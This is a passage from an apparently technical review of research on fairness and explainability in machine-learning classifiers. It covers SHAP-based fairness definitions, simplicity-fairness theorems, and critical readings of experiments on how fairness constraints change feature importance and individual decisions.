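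The second step, which splits each group's value among the features, is more informative. A feature can widen the gap by helping both groups but one more than the other, and reducing its role then lowers both approval rates. If it instead helps one group and hurts the other, reducing its role raises the disadvantaged group's rate. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues also point out that parity for the full model doesn't make the features' contributions equal across groups, because positive and negative differences can cancel. Parity for every subset of the features would guarantee equal contributions.

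These decompositions are not unique. Begley and colleagues found that marital status widened the gap between men and women. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues used the same census data with five related ways of dividing the payout, most of which showed marital status disadvantaging men. One difference is that Begley and colleagues leave a feature out by averaging over its possible values, while Amri-Jouidel and colleagues drop it. A statement that a feature "causes" part of a parity gap therefore needs to include the method used.

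### Equal treatment

Mougan and colleagues argue that equal outcomes poorly express the liberal principle that people should be treated alike whatever their group. They say a model achieves equal treatment if the full list of a person's attributions is statistically independent of Z. This means the two groups must have the same distribution of attributions, including the combinations in which they occur.

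Equal treatment implies demographic parity. A person's score is the sum of her attributions plus the average score, which is the same for everyone. If the lists of attributions have the same distribution in both groups, then their sums and the scores do too. Any single cut-off therefore gives both groups the same approval rate.

The converse fails. Let Z be 1 in one group and 0 in the other, with groups of equal size, and let

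X₁ = Z + noise, X₂ = −Z + noise, score = X₁ + X₂,

where the two noise terms are independent of each other and of Z. Z cancels out of the score, so the outcomes match. The attributions are X₁ − ½ and X₂ + ½. They average +½ and −½ in the group with Z = 1, and −½ and +½ in the other. If the noise is standard normal, someone shown the scores of one random person from each group could only guess who belongs where. Someone shown their attributions could get it right 84% of the time.

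Mougan and colleagues' counterexample relies on the same cancellation. Their calculation subtracts each group's own average from the features, whereas SHAP subtracts the overall average. Using the overall average only makes the groups' attributions differ more.

They turn the definition into a test by training a second model, the inspector, to predict Z from the attributions. If the inspector beats guessing on new cases by more than chance would explain, the original model violates equal treatment, and explaining the inspector shows which features are responsible. If it doesn't, the original model may still violate equal treatment, since a better inspector might have succeeded. Unlike a test of equalized odds, this test needs no record of who repaid. Mougan Navarro (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, therefore proposes it for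 checking a deployed model before outcomes are available.

Equal treatment is a very strict requirement. In a linear model, each attribution is the feature's value, shifted and multiplied by its weight, so every feature with a non-zero weight must have the same distribution in both groups. If income is distributed differently in the two groups, its weight must be zero. The constrained lender fails because its attributions for time at address average −0.24 in group A and +0.24 in group B. It would pass only if the weights on both its features were zero. More generally, a linear model that reaches parity by offsetting one group difference with another violates equal treatment.

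It is also debatable whether the definition captures treatment. A lender that scores everyone by income alone applies the same formula to all applicants. Most people would call that equal treatment, but under this definition it is unequal whenever the groups' incomes differ.

### Comparing people with the same relevant features

Popoola and Sheppard give a definition that avoids this objection. They call explanations fair if

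P(explanation | relevant features, Z = A) = P(explanation | relevant features, Z = B).

Among people who are identical in every feature relevant to the task, the distribution of explanations should be the same in each group. Relevant features exclude Z and its proxies. The lender that uses only income meets this condition if income counts as relevant, because two applicants with the same income get the same explanation.

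Whether the constrained lender passes depends on whether time at address counts as a relevant feature. If it does, the lender passes automatically, because its model doesn't use Z and people with the same features therefore always get the same explanation. If time at address counts as a proxy, the lender fails, because at any given income people in group A have typically lived longer at their address and receive more negative attributions for it. Income also carries information about Z, so somebody has to decide which features are legitimate, and the definition provides no criterion for deciding.

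Passing does not establish whether parity holds, as the income-only lender shows. The definition also applies only to the explanation the lender chooses to give. A lender with group-specific thresholds can pass by explaining the score and leaving out the cut-off, but would fail if it explained the margin and listed group membership as a reason.

Popoola and Sheppard go further, claiming that methods with access only to a model's inputs and outputs are "structurally incapable" of certifying this kind of fairness, because a fair and an unfair model can yield identical explanations. Their proof sketch supports a narrower claim. They define fairness in terms of explanations, so two models that yield the same explanation for every applicant must both pass or both fail. The sketch concerns models whose explanations agree on the cases an auditor examines but may differ elsewhere, which is a good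 argument for examining real applicants. An auditor with the explanations and group membership of a large sample of applicants could test whether a model meets the definition, once someone had settled which features are relevant.

The survey also cites Begley and colleagues for the finding that explanations are systematically worse for minorities, but their paper is instead about how features contribute to accuracy and to the parity gap.

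### When some combinations of features are impossible

Attributions divide a number among features, whereas a formal explanation is a smallest set of features whose values guarantee the decision, whatever the other features are. One could call a decision fair if it has a formal explanation that includes no protected feature. *Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features* (Cooper and Bousdira, 2026) shows that this definition fails if one ignores which combinations of feature values can occur.

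In one of their examples, an adoption agency compares the races of a child and two prospective parents. They assume that the agency may consider whether the child matches each parent, but not whether the parents match each other, since that could discriminate against mixed-race couples. The agency approves if the child matches both parents, or if the child matches neither and the parents match each other. Only five of the eight combinations of matches and mismatches are possible, because any two matches imply the third.

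| Child and first parent | Child and second parent | The two parents | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Same | Approve |
| Same | Different | Different | Refuse |
| Different | Same | Different | Refuse |
| Different | Different | Same | Approve |
| Different | Different | Different | Refuse |

The agency approves exactly those couples who share a race. For a family in the first row, however, the formula alone yields the explanation that the child matches both parents, which looks acceptable. Once the impossible combinations are excluded, "the parents match" is enough to guarantee approval, and it covers two rows instead of one. Cooper and Bousdira keep this broader explanation and discard the narrower one it contains, so the decision counts as unfair.

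An explanation that ignores impossible combinations of features can also make a fair decision look unfair. Suppose a free training course is open to people who are neither employed nor on maternity leave. Only employed people can be on maternity leave, so eligibility depends only on employment, but an explanation that ignores this constraint would also list maternity leave as a factor.

The simplest test of functional dependence, changing Z and seeing whether the decision changes, can fail here too. Suppose an employer denies a bonus to all women, and only women can take a certain kind of leave. A woman on that leave has no otherwise identical male colleague, so there is no case to compare with hers. The formal explanation still identifies her sex as the reason she was denied the bonus.

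Cooper and Bousdira prove that the difficulty disappears if no constraint links protected to unprotected features, so that a classifier that passes the simple test has only fair explanations. But a constraint, in their sense, makes a combination of feature values impossible, not just unlikely, so a postcode that predicts race 95% of the time imposes none. Without such constraints, a classifier that ignores race and relies on postcode passes all their tests, however large its parity gap. Their method therefore improves the analysis of functional dependence but not of ordinary statistical dependence. It is also demanding to compute. Standard logic solvers can handle the simple test, but checking that every decision has a fair explanation is several levels harder by the best known bounds.

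### Simple rules

Another way to make decisions explainable is to use a rule simple enough to read. Supporters argue that people can inspect such a rule and fix the problems they find. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, prove that simplicity also reduces fairness.

They call a rule simple if it sorts applicants into cells by fixing some features and ignoring the others, gives everyone in a cell the cell's average value, and puts people of different value together in at least one cell. Dropping variables produces such rules, and so do short decision trees. The decision-maker then approves applicants from the best cell downwards until the places run out. Take 100 applicants from each group:

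| Steady job | Savings | Chance of repaying | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 90% | 48 | 12 |
| Yes | No | 60% | 24 | 16 |
| No | Yes | 50% | 16 | 20 |
| No | No | 20% | 12 | 52 |

The table reflects most of the theorem's assumptions. Group membership makes no difference to repayment once the features are known, and every combination of features occurs in both groups. The ratio of A to B is higher for better combinations, which is how Kleinberg and Mullainathan define disadvantage. They also assume that different sets of applicants don't have equal averages by coincidence.

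Suppose the lender has 50 loans to give and chooses at random among applicants its rule ranks equally. The expected results are:

| Rule | Loans to group B | Loans repaid |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone with a steady job | 14.0 | 39.0 |
| B applicants with a job and savings first, then others with a job | 18.9 | 39.8 |
| Anyone with a job and savings | 10.0 | 45.0 |
| A applicants with a job | 0 | 40.0 |

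The second rule does better than the simple one on both repayment and group B's share of the loans. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that for every simple rule, there is another rule that does at least as well on both measures for any number of loans, and strictly better on both for some number of loans.

When the simple rule ignores Z, the proof is short. A cell that mixes applicants of different value contains some who are better than its average. Every combination of features occurs in both groups, so some of these better applicants belong to B. Giving a few of those in B their own cell and approving them earlier raises both the quality of the approved applicants and the share from B. The proof is harder when the simple rule already separates the groups, and it then needs the disadvantage condition. Kleinberg and Mullainathan show that a difference in the groups' average value is not enough.

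The theorem guarantees that some more complex rule is better, but a given one may not be. The third rule uses both features and earns the most repayments, but it gives group B fewer loans than the simple rule. The second rule meets the theorem's standard by favouring B applicants over A applicants with identical features. In this example, no rule that ignores Z meets that standard, because savings predict repayment but are more common in A. The theorem could therefore be of little help to a US lender that is not allowed to use Z.

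"Fairer" here means a larger share for group B, which isn't the same as parity. With only 12 loans, the job-only rule would give about nine to A and three to B, while the second rule would give all 12 to B and so widen the parity gap. Agarwal, in *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Interpretability in Machine Learning*, objects that if fairness is measured by group B's share, a perfectly accurate rule need not count as perfectly fair. He instead adds up the errors, giving at least as much weight to those that hurt group B (refusing its good applicants, approving bad ones from A) as to those that hurt group A. With this measure he proves, without the disadvantage condition, that for every simple rule there is a more complex one that is both fairer and more accurate. He notes that the framework doesn't cover linear classifiers, so neither result applies to a scorecard that adds up points for every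 feature.

The last rule in the table illustrates a second theorem. Among applicants with steady jobs, 80% of those in A would repay but only 73% of those in B, because fewer applicants in B have savings. A lender that sees only jobs can therefore get more repayments by choosing applicants from A first. If it also saw savings, knowing an applicant's group would not improve its predictions. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that any rule that ignores Z and lumps together applicants of different value creates this incentive to discriminate. They see a parallel in laws that stop employers from asking job applicants about criminal records. In a large field experiment by Agan and Starr, racial gaps in callbacks grew after such laws took effect, possibly because employers used race as a substitute for the missing records.

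A simplified summary of a system merges people in the same way as the decision rules in these theorems, which is one reason it can show a gap that the system doesn't have. Suppose the lender sets a cut-off of 75% for A and 40% for B. It then approves A applicants who have both a job and savings, and B applicants who have either, which is 48% of each group. The most faithful summary that uses only one condition is "approve applicants with savings", which reproduces 84% of the decisions in each group. But it approves 64% of A and 32% of B, so anyone who judged the lender by this summary would see a gap of 32 percentage points instead of zero.

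## Experiments comparing feature importance before and after a fairness constraint

In theory, a fairness constraint makes a model rely less on some features and more on others. Researchers can test this by training a model twice on the same data, once for accuracy alone and once under a constraint, and comparing how much each feature contributes to the predictions. They usually measure a feature's contribution by the average size of its SHAP values over many people, ignoring whether it raised or lowered their scores.

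### Three datasets and four kinds of model

Anderson and Visweswaran made this comparison on three datasets of medical and criminal-justice records. The first has seven yes-or-no features, including race, for predicting urinary tract infection in feverish children aged two or under at a Pittsburgh hospital. The second, COMPAS, is named after a risk tool that US courts use and has nine features for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. The third has 210 features for predicting whether a heart patient on blood thinners will have a major bleed within a year. The protected attribute was race, which they reduced to Black and non-Black.

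The study used four kinds of model on each dataset: logistic regression, a random forest (which averages many decision trees), XGBoost (which adds trees one at a time, each correcting the ones before) and a neural network. Each model was then retrained under an equalized-odds constraint using exponentiated gradient. This method fits a model, measures how far the groups' error rates differ, reweights the training cases to penalize that difference, and fits another model. After many rounds, it keeps a mixture of the fitted models and picks one at random for each prediction.

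Anderson and Visweswaran measured disparity as the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates. The constraint reduced disparity from 0.29–0.54, depending on the model, to 0.03–0.16 on the infection data, and from 0.31–0.40 to 0.03–0.07 on the recidivism data. On the bleeding data, disparity was already below 0.08 before the constraint.

To compare explanations, features were ranked by the average size of their SHAP values, and the Spearman correlation was calculated between the rankings before and after the fairness constraint. A correlation of 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order. The table also gives each model's accuracy before and after the constraint.

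| Model | Infection (7 features) | Recidivism (9 features) | Bleeding (210 features) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.96 (accuracy 0.73 → 0.64) | 0.95 (0.75 → 0.74) | 0.96 (0.68 → 0.68) |
| Random forest | 0.93 (0.71 → 0.65) | 0.85 (0.74 → 0.72) | 0.93 (0.99 → 0.99) |
| XGBoost | 0.82 (0.75 → 0.62) | 0.88 (0.74 → 0.73) | 0.95 (0.98 → 0.98) |
| Neural network | 0.61 (0.75 → 0.64) | 0.67 (0.74 → 0.65) | 0.91 (0.99 → 0.99) |

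Logistic regression kept nearly the same feature ranking on every dataset. The neural networks' rankings changed most, but much less on the bleeding data than on the two small datasets.

Anderson and Visweswaran also ranked the features separately for each racial group. The rankings can shift by different amounts even though one model scores both groups, because a feature's SHAP values depend on the values people have. On the small datasets, neither group's explanations were consistently more stable. For the neural network on the infection data, the correlation was 0.57 for Black children and 0.75 for the others. On the recidivism data, the neural network's correlation was higher for Black defendants than for the others (0.80 against 0.70), but the random forest's was lower (0.72 against 0.87). On the bleeding data, the correlation was lower for non-Black patients with every model, and the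 gap was largest with the neural network (0.76 against 0.92).

### How much reordering a correlation represents

The Spearman correlation for n features without ties is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1)),

where d is the number of places a feature moved. With seven features this is 1 minus the sum of d² divided by 56. If two neighbours swap places, the sum is 2 and the correlation is 0.96. Logistic regression's 0.96 on the infection data therefore represents a single swap, and the random forest's 0.93 represents two. The network's 0.61 is a bigger change, for example one feature moving four places while two neighbours swap elsewhere. A swap can also come from changing the kind of model. Before any constraint, age ranked third in the logistic regression for infections and fourth in XGBoost.

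With 210 features, reversing the order of the top ten would lower the correlation by only 0.0002. The 0.91 for the bleeding network therefore depends almost entirely on features too unimportant to appear in most explanations. It doesn't show whether the main reasons stayed the same, and comparing it with the 0.61 for infections is nearly meaningless.

The significance tests are weaker evidence than the correlations themselves. Anderson and Visweswaran tested each correlation against the null hypothesis that it is zero, and took a failure to reject this as a sign that the rankings differ. But failing to reject it means only that the data can't rule out unrelated rankings, which happens easily with seven features. At their stricter significance level of 0.001, seven-feature rankings count as stable only if they are identical or differ by one swap of neighbours. With 210 features, any correlation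 above about 0.23 counts as stable. The random forest's 0.93 on the infection data is therefore treated as a significant difference, while the network's 0.76 for non-Black bleeding patients is treated as stable. Anderson and Visweswaran caution that the test doesn't measure the size of a change.

### Models that failed and models that were too good

The lowest overall correlation comes from a network that had almost stopped predicting infections. Under the constraint, its recall (the share of infected children it detected) fell from 0.53 to 0.01. The reported rates are consistent with a test set of 387 children, 138 of them infected, in which the unconstrained network detected 73 infections and the constrained one detected 2. A model that flags almost nobody easily satisfies equalized odds, because its true and false positive rates are near zero in both groups. No hospital would use the constrained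 network, so the change in its explanations has little practical relevance.

The recidivism network also lost nine points of accuracy, far more than the other models on that dataset, so the two largest changes in explanation occurred in networks that had become noticeably worse. Poor performance can't fully explain these changes, though, because logistic regression lost nine points on the infection data and kept almost the same ranking.

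Anderson and Visweswaran's random forest performed suspiciously well on the bleeding data. Chaudhary, Nourelahi and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Predicts Bleeding Risk in Atrial Fibrillation Patients*, had studied the same 24,468 patients, of whom 553 bled within a year. Their random forest gave a random patient who bled a higher risk than a random patient who didn't 76% of the time. Anderson and Visweswaran's did so 99% of the time. The precision and recall that Anderson and Visweswaran report also imply that about half of their 15,959 test cases, or roughly 8,000, were bleeds, many more than the 553 in the cohort.

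Bleeds are rare, and researchers often multiply rare cases to balance the training data. *Machine Learning-Based Bleeding Risk Predictions in Atrial Fibrillation Patients*, the preprint of the original study, describes both multiplying bleeds and dropping other patients. Anderson and Visweswaran don't mention balancing the data, but they probably did it before setting aside the test cases. Copies or artificial near-copies of the same patient could then have landed in both the training and the test data, and a flexible model could have memorized them. Logistic regression is much less able to memorize cases, and it scored 74%, close to the original study's score.

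A model that is right 99% of the time has almost no gap in error rates between groups, so an equalized-odds constraint changes it little. The explanations on the bleeding data may have stayed stable for this reason alone, so the result is weak evidence that larger datasets keep explanations stable.

### How much rankings change without a constraint

Training a neural network or a random forest involves random choices, so two models trained on the same data can rank features differently. Anderson and Visweswaran don't report how much their rankings would have changed if they had retrained the unconstrained models. Studies in other fields give some idea of how large such changes can be.

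*A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) retrained models with different random seeds and compared the SHAP rankings of 47 features across 190 pairs of runs. The average correlation was 0.917 for a linear model and between 0.76 and 0.79 for two kinds of tree ensemble. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Football Performance Analysis* (2026) reports greater stability on elite football data, with 0.990 for random forests and 0.909 for neural networks.

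The constrained forests (0.85 to 0.93) changed no more than the retrained forests in the freight study, but more than those in the football study. The recidivism network's 0.67 is well below the 0.909 for football networks, so the constraint probably had an effect there. These studies used different data and different numbers of features, so subtracting the freight or football figures from Anderson and Visweswaran's would not give the effect of the constraint.

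Correlated features are especially likely to swap importance ranks when a model is retrained. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) classed the order of 23% of feature pairs as unstable across 50 models trained on the same data with different seeds and evaluated on the same test cases. Proxies are correlated with Z and often with one another, so the features that a fairness constraint should affect most may also have some of the noisiest ranks.

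The explanation method also adds noise. KernelSHAP, which Anderson and Visweswaran used for logistic regression, estimates SHAP values by sampling. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) reports that, over repeated runs on one type of neural network, the top-ranked feature for a person stayed first about 96% of the time on two datasets, but only 70% of the time on a consumer-credit dataset with ordinary sampling.

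A better experiment would train perhaps 20 unconstrained and 20 constrained models. If the constraint affects feature importance, rankings should differ more between the two sets than within each. Exponentiated gradient produces a mixture of models, so the unconstrained models should also be mixtures. Mixing averages the models' SHAP values, which can alter a ranking even without a constraint. Anderson and Visweswaran don't explain how they computed SHAP values for their mixtures.

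### Varying one correlation in synthetic data

Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, avoided most of these problems by using synthetic data. They generated two features, X₁ and X₂, and a binary variable Z, and chose the formula for the probability of a favourable outcome. They raised the correlation between X₁ and Z from 0 towards 1, drawing 30 samples to estimate error. All their models were logistic regressions. Some had no fairness adjustment, and others used reweighting, exponentiated gradient under various constraints, or a post-processing method related to equalized odds.

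In Scenario A, the chance of a favourable outcome is σ(X₁ + X₂ + Z + 1), where σ converts any number into a probability. Z affects the outcome directly, as it would if past decisions had been biased. X₁ and X₂ are both relevant, and X₂ is uncorrelated with Z. An ordinary model that includes Z gives X₁ a steady influence, however strongly X₁ and Z are correlated. If the engineer drops Z, the influence of X₁ grows with the correlation because X₁ acts as a proxy for Z. A demographic-parity constraint instead reduces both the influence of X₁ and the model's accuracy.

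In Scenario B, the outcome has probability σ(X₂ + 1). X₁ and Z have no effect on it, though X₂ has a correlation of 0.5 with Z. An unconstrained model gains no accuracy from using X₁, but under exponentiated gradient, X₁ gained influence as its correlation with Z rose, whether the constraint was demographic parity, equalized odds or either of two others. X₂ also gained influence, because X₁ offset the gap that X₂ creates, as time at address did for income in the lender's model.

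Grabowicz and colleagues present these results as charts, but the linear formula for zero covariance can illustrate the size of the effect. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are independent and the unconstrained weights are (0, 1). When X₁ is unrelated to Z, the constraint forces both weights to 0, because the model cannot use X₂ without violating it. When the correlation between X₁ and Z is 0.5, the weights are (−0.5, 0.5), so the irrelevant feature has as much influence as the relevant one.

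This is a much cleaner test of cause and effect than comparing two rankings from real data, because Grabowicz and colleagues know which features affect the outcome and can watch X₁'s influence change along with its correlation with Z. Random retraining would not produce such a trend, and mixing several models that all ignore X₁ would not create a dependence on it. Logistic regression was the most stable kind of model that Anderson and Visweswaran tested, but this result shows that its explanations can change a great deal if the data contain a suitable proxy.

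Reweighting and the post-processing method kept the influence of X₁ and X₂ steady in both scenarios by using Z directly. In Scenario B, this made Z a factor in decisions even though the original outcomes didn't depend on it. Grabowicz and colleagues call this reverse discrimination. Someone who wants equal approval rates could reply that X₂ differs between the groups, so a lender that keeps using it has to offset the difference.

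### The same methods on real records

Grabowicz and colleagues repeated the comparison on three public datasets. The protected attribute was race in COMPAS and sex in the German credit and Adult census data. For each dataset, they tracked the influence of the protected attribute and of the two features most correlated with it. These features were age and the number of prior offences in COMPAS, age and the number of dependents in the credit data, and being a husband and a category of marital status in the census data. They ran 30 trials on the first two datasets and 10 on the third.

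Grabowicz and colleagues designed a method to remove Z's influence while preserving that of the other features. Most of the other fairness methods achieved smaller gaps in favourable outcomes, but they were significantly less accurate and either used Z or changed the influence of at least one of the two correlated features. The researchers' main example is exponentiated gradient on COMPAS.

They call a change in a correlated feature's influence "induced discrimination", which assumes that the feature's original influence was legitimate. They know whether it was in the synthetic scenarios, but on real data their reference is a model trained on records that may reflect bias. They also made COMPAS more biased by deleting 500 records of Black defendants who had not reoffended. If they chose these records at random, the deletion would mainly change the weight on race in a logistic regression that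 includes race, so the other weights could still serve as a reference, but any bias already in the data would remain. For example, if police arrested Black people more readily, the count of prior offences would reflect that bias, and a model that relied less on this count might be an improvement.

Adjusting outputs after training can also change feature contributions, provided the explanation covers the decisions and not just the score. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues applied an equalized-odds correction to predictions on the census data, then split the true positive rate between the sexes and among the features. After the correction, men accounted for 52% of the rate and women for 48%, and the features' contributions differed less between the sexes.

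### Simulated loan applicants

*Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers* (Inácio, Kokkinogenis and colleagues, 2025) simulates a population in which members of two groups apply for loans. Members of group A tend to be wealthier than the other group and are more likely to have a job (90% against 70%) or own a house (60% against 30%). Trusting members can join a network and exchange money, which mostly benefits group A because its members start with more trust. Applicants whose scores pass a threshold get a loan, except that the simulation flips 5% of the results at random.

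Inácio and colleagues varied the percentage by which prejudice raised group A's scores and lowered group B's, and how small a share of the population B was. Four settings of each gave 16 scenarios. They excluded wealth, credit score, education and trust from the models' inputs, then compared several fairness methods on two models, one trained on all the data at once and the other updated in batches. A demographic-parity constraint gave the fairest results in all 16 scenarios for the first model and in 15 for the second.

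To see how the constraint changed the models' use of features, the researchers computed second-order Shapley values, which measure what a pair of features contributes jointly beyond their separate contributions. Before the constraint, a few features and pairs dominated. In the least biased scenario, loan history dominated, and afterwards its influence spread to other features. In the most biased scenario, the loan amount lost much of its influence, but the strongest pair stayed strong, apparently because weakening it would have reduced accuracy too much. Some contributions changed from positive to negative.

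Inácio and colleagues describe the result as "more balanced contributions", but this balance may be a disadvantage for a refused applicant. If one feature accounts for 60% of a low score, a letter that names it explains most of the refusal. If ten features account for 10% each, a letter that names four of them explains only 40% of the score.

The evidence for this pattern is thin. Inácio and colleagues show one randomly chosen case for each kind of model at each of two levels of bias, although they say the patterns hold for most cases. The constrained models were again mixtures from exponentiated gradient, and averaging models that rely on different features would by itself spread influence across features. The simulation allowed a stronger test, because its designers know the rule that decides who qualifies. They could have checked whether the constrained or the unconstrained model was closer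 to that rule, but they only compared the two models with each other.

### Knock-on effects of fairness methods

Nizhnichenkov, Nair and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining knock-on effects of bias mitigation*, looked for people whom fairness methods make worse off. They tested seven methods on synthetic recruitment data, the census data and records of a Portuguese bank's marketing campaign. For each pairing of method and dataset, they trained a decision tree to describe the people whose outcomes had improved or worsened. They conclude that every method harms some people "solely on account of" the mitigation, and they put the harmed group at 5.7% to 21.1% of the population.

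This conclusion doesn't follow from their design. They compared each constrained prediction with the person's true label, not with the unconstrained model's prediction. A person with a favourable label counts as harmed if the constrained model misclassifies her, even if the unconstrained model made the same mistake. The share of people whose outcome "didn't change" is therefore the constrained model's accuracy, and the two match almost exactly in the reported results. On the bank data, the unconstrained model was already wrong about 10% of customers, and most of the constrained models were wrong about the same share. Any classifier that misclassifies some people with favourable labels would have a harmed group by this measure.

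Their figures show that one method, which re-encodes the data to hide group membership, lowered accuracy on the recruitment data from 83.1% to 66.9%. At least 16% of its predictions must therefore have differed from the original model's. But finding out who lost an offer because of the method would require comparing the two models' predictions for each person, as Krco and colleagues did.

The fairness methods also did not always improve fairness. On the census data, the unprivileged group's rate of favourable predictions was 55% of the other group's before any intervention. Three of the seven methods lowered this ratio to between 39% and 44%. Researchers studying how these methods change explanations should first check that the model became fairer, as Anderson and Visweswaran did.

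The decision trees produced readable rules but found few of the people whom the constraint made worse off. According to one rule, applicants to company C would do worse if they played rugby, spoke no foreign language and had a bachelor's degree with a grade between 55 and 68. The tree behind that rule found 34% of the people with worse outcomes, the highest share for any tree. In about half of the 21 combinations of method and dataset, the tree found almost none. (Nizhnichenkov and colleagues call these figures precision, but they behave like recall, because their average weighted by group size equals the trees' overall accuracy.) These trees would therefore rarely give an auditor a useful short description of who loses from a constraint.

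### Whether the new reliance is worse

The synthetic scenarios and Lipton and colleagues' hiring example show that a fairness constraint can shift a model's reliance from relevant features to irrelevant ones. The comparisons on real data are consistent with such shifts, but in most of them, factors other than the constraint could also have changed the feature ranking.

A low correlation between rankings does not mean the new explanation is worse. Suppose race ranked second of the seven features in the infection model, and the constraint moved it to last place while the other features kept their order. Race would drop five places and five other features would each rise one, giving a correlation of 0.46. This is lower than any value Anderson and Visweswaran found, but the change would be the desired repair, since using race had built bias into the original tool.

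A high correlation can also hide a harmful change. If the top two features swap places, the main reason in a refusal letter changes, but the correlation across the seven features is still 0.96. Because the rankings use only the size of SHAP values, not their sign, a feature could also switch from helping applicants to hurting them without changing rank.

As with Hardt and colleagues' two cases, judging a change in the model's reliance on its features requires knowing what those features mean. *FAIM*, a study of medical prediction, describes a method that chooses a fairer model from a set of nearly equally accurate ones. When the method was applied to emergency-department data, the patient's description of pain was less important in the fairer model. This could make the model worse if pain signals an urgent condition, or better if the description depends on how well staff understood the patient.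 The SHAP values would be the same in either case, so clinicians would have to judge whether the change is an improvement.

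## Experiments on who gets a different decision and what reason they are given

Feature rankings average over many people, so they can't show whether a constraint changed one applicant's decision or the reason she gets for it. Both can depend on which model the lender picks from several that perform about equally well but behave differently, a situation researchers call multiplicity. *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (2026) distinguishes predictive multiplicity, where such models make conflicting predictions, from explanation multiplicity, where several explanations of the same case look equally plausible.

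### Whose decisions change

Krco and colleagues trained a neural network for accuracy alone on each of five datasets: US census incomes (Adult), Dutch census occupations, COMPAS, a bank's marketing records and credit-card defaults. They then applied five methods for demographic parity:

- Learned representations re-encode the data to hide Z.
- Adversarial debiasing trains the model against a second model that tries to guess Z.
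- Exponentiated gradient is the method Anderson and Visweswaran used.
- Reject option classification flips the decisions the original network was least sure of.
- Threshold optimization uses group thresholds.

Fewer than 9% of the people whose decision changed under at least one method had it changed under every method. This was true both for the methods that aimed at parity and for those that aimed at equalized odds. For the parity methods on the credit data, the share was below 2%.

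The small overlap on the credit data is less striking given that reject option changed only 0.42% of decisions there, while exponentiated gradient changed 18.41% on average. Even if exponentiated gradient had changed every decision that reject option did, the overlap could hardly have exceeded 0.42/18.41, or 2.3%.

Some of the disagreement also arises because the methods reach parity in different ways. On the Adult data, the original network gave a favourable prediction to 28% of men and 9% of women. Reject option cut the men's rate to 9% and left the women's rate unchanged. Learned representations brought both rates to between 17% and 18%. The two models had similar accuracy (82.3% and 81.7%) and similar parity, but women could gain only from learned representations.

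Chance matters too. Krco and colleagues ran each method ten times on the Adult data:

| Method | Decisions changed in an average run | Decisions changed in all ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Reject option | 11.17% | 11.17% |
| Threshold optimization | 8.57% | 8.49% |
| Adversarial debiasing | 11.55% | 4.15% |
| Learned representations | 11.66% | 2.40% |
| Exponentiated gradient | 18.89% | 0.06% |

Reject option is deterministic, so it changes the same people's decisions every time. With exponentiated gradient, almost nobody's decision changed in every run. Part of the reason may be that this method picks one of its fitted models at random for each prediction, so a person's decision could vary even without retraining. The method was more stable on COMPAS, where it changed 31.12% of decisions on average and 29.70% in every run.

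Exponentiated gradient was also the least accurate of these methods on the Adult data, at 77.0%. Predicting a low income for everybody would be right about 76% of the time, so calling its accuracy "similar" to that of the others overstates it. Over 37% of its changes on this dataset did not help parity, because they took favourable predictions away from women or gave them to men.

Krco and colleagues compared every fair model with a single original network, but did not retrain that network without a fairness constraint as a control. Retraining alone would also have changed some decisions, so the table doesn't show how much of the instability is due to the constraints. This matters less for reject option and threshold optimization, which keep the original network and adjust only its outputs.

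### Whether constraints add arbitrariness

A fairness constraint can increase multiplicity, even though it rules models out. *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Long, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a decision-maker sets one cut-off on one feature. The most accurate cut-off is 0, where the average of the gaps between groups in true and false positive rates is 0.15. If this average may not exceed 0.1, the decision-maker has to move the cut-off, and one position above 0 and another below it are equally accurate and equally fair. The constraint therefore replaces a single best rule with two, which give different decisions to everyone whose feature value lies between the two cut-offs.

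Long and colleagues also trained random forests on the records of 14,509 US high-school students to predict whether their grades were above the median, changing only the random seed. Without a fairness intervention, the forests mostly gave the same predictions. With one, they still did so for roughly half of the students, but for 20% they split almost evenly. On a sample of 50,000 Brazilian exam records, fairness methods cut the gap in error rates from 0.28 to 0.04, while accuracy fell only from 67% to 66%. Two of the methods made predictions more consistent for half of the people and much less consistent for the other half. A third, called Leveraging, produced models that gave the same prediction in 90% of cases.

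These comparisons probably exaggerate the increase, because they measure how much a person's score varies between models. Suppose half of the unconstrained models score a student 0.49 and half 0.51. They split evenly on her decision, but her scores vary by only about 0.01. A fairness method that outputs 0 or 1 instead of a probability would raise that variation to about 0.5 without changing any decisions. Reject option outputs 0 or 1, and most scores from exponentiated gradient are close to 0 or 1. The share of people who get conflicting decisions would be a better measure. Long and colleagues define this measure, but their plots compare the variation in scores.

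Their remedy is to average several fair models. With 30 models on the Brazilian data and 17 on the student data, the least stable scores became as stable as those of unconstrained forests, and the gap in error rates stayed low. They also prove that two such averages of m models each differ by ν or more on a given person with probability at most

4 × exp(−ν²m/2).

For a difference of 0.1, this bound falls to 5% only at about 880 models, so the support for using 30 comes from the experiments. Averaging makes the decision depend less on the seed, but it requires training many models. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the average will satisfy the constraint.

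### Reranking within groups

A constraint can also change how people rank within a group, as the theory of models without Z predicts. In *Reranking individuals*, Goethals, Favier and Calders (2024) measured this change with neural networks on five datasets. They used Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

Methods that adjust only the outputs do not change the scores, so tau is 1. Adversarial debiasing on the Adult data gave a tau of 0.780 among women and 0.812 among men, which means it reversed the order of about one pair in ten. On COMPAS it reversed only 3% to 4% of pairs within each group. A method that edits the features while preserving their order within each group reversed 12% to 14% of pairs on Adult, because a model trained on the edited features can still combine them differently.

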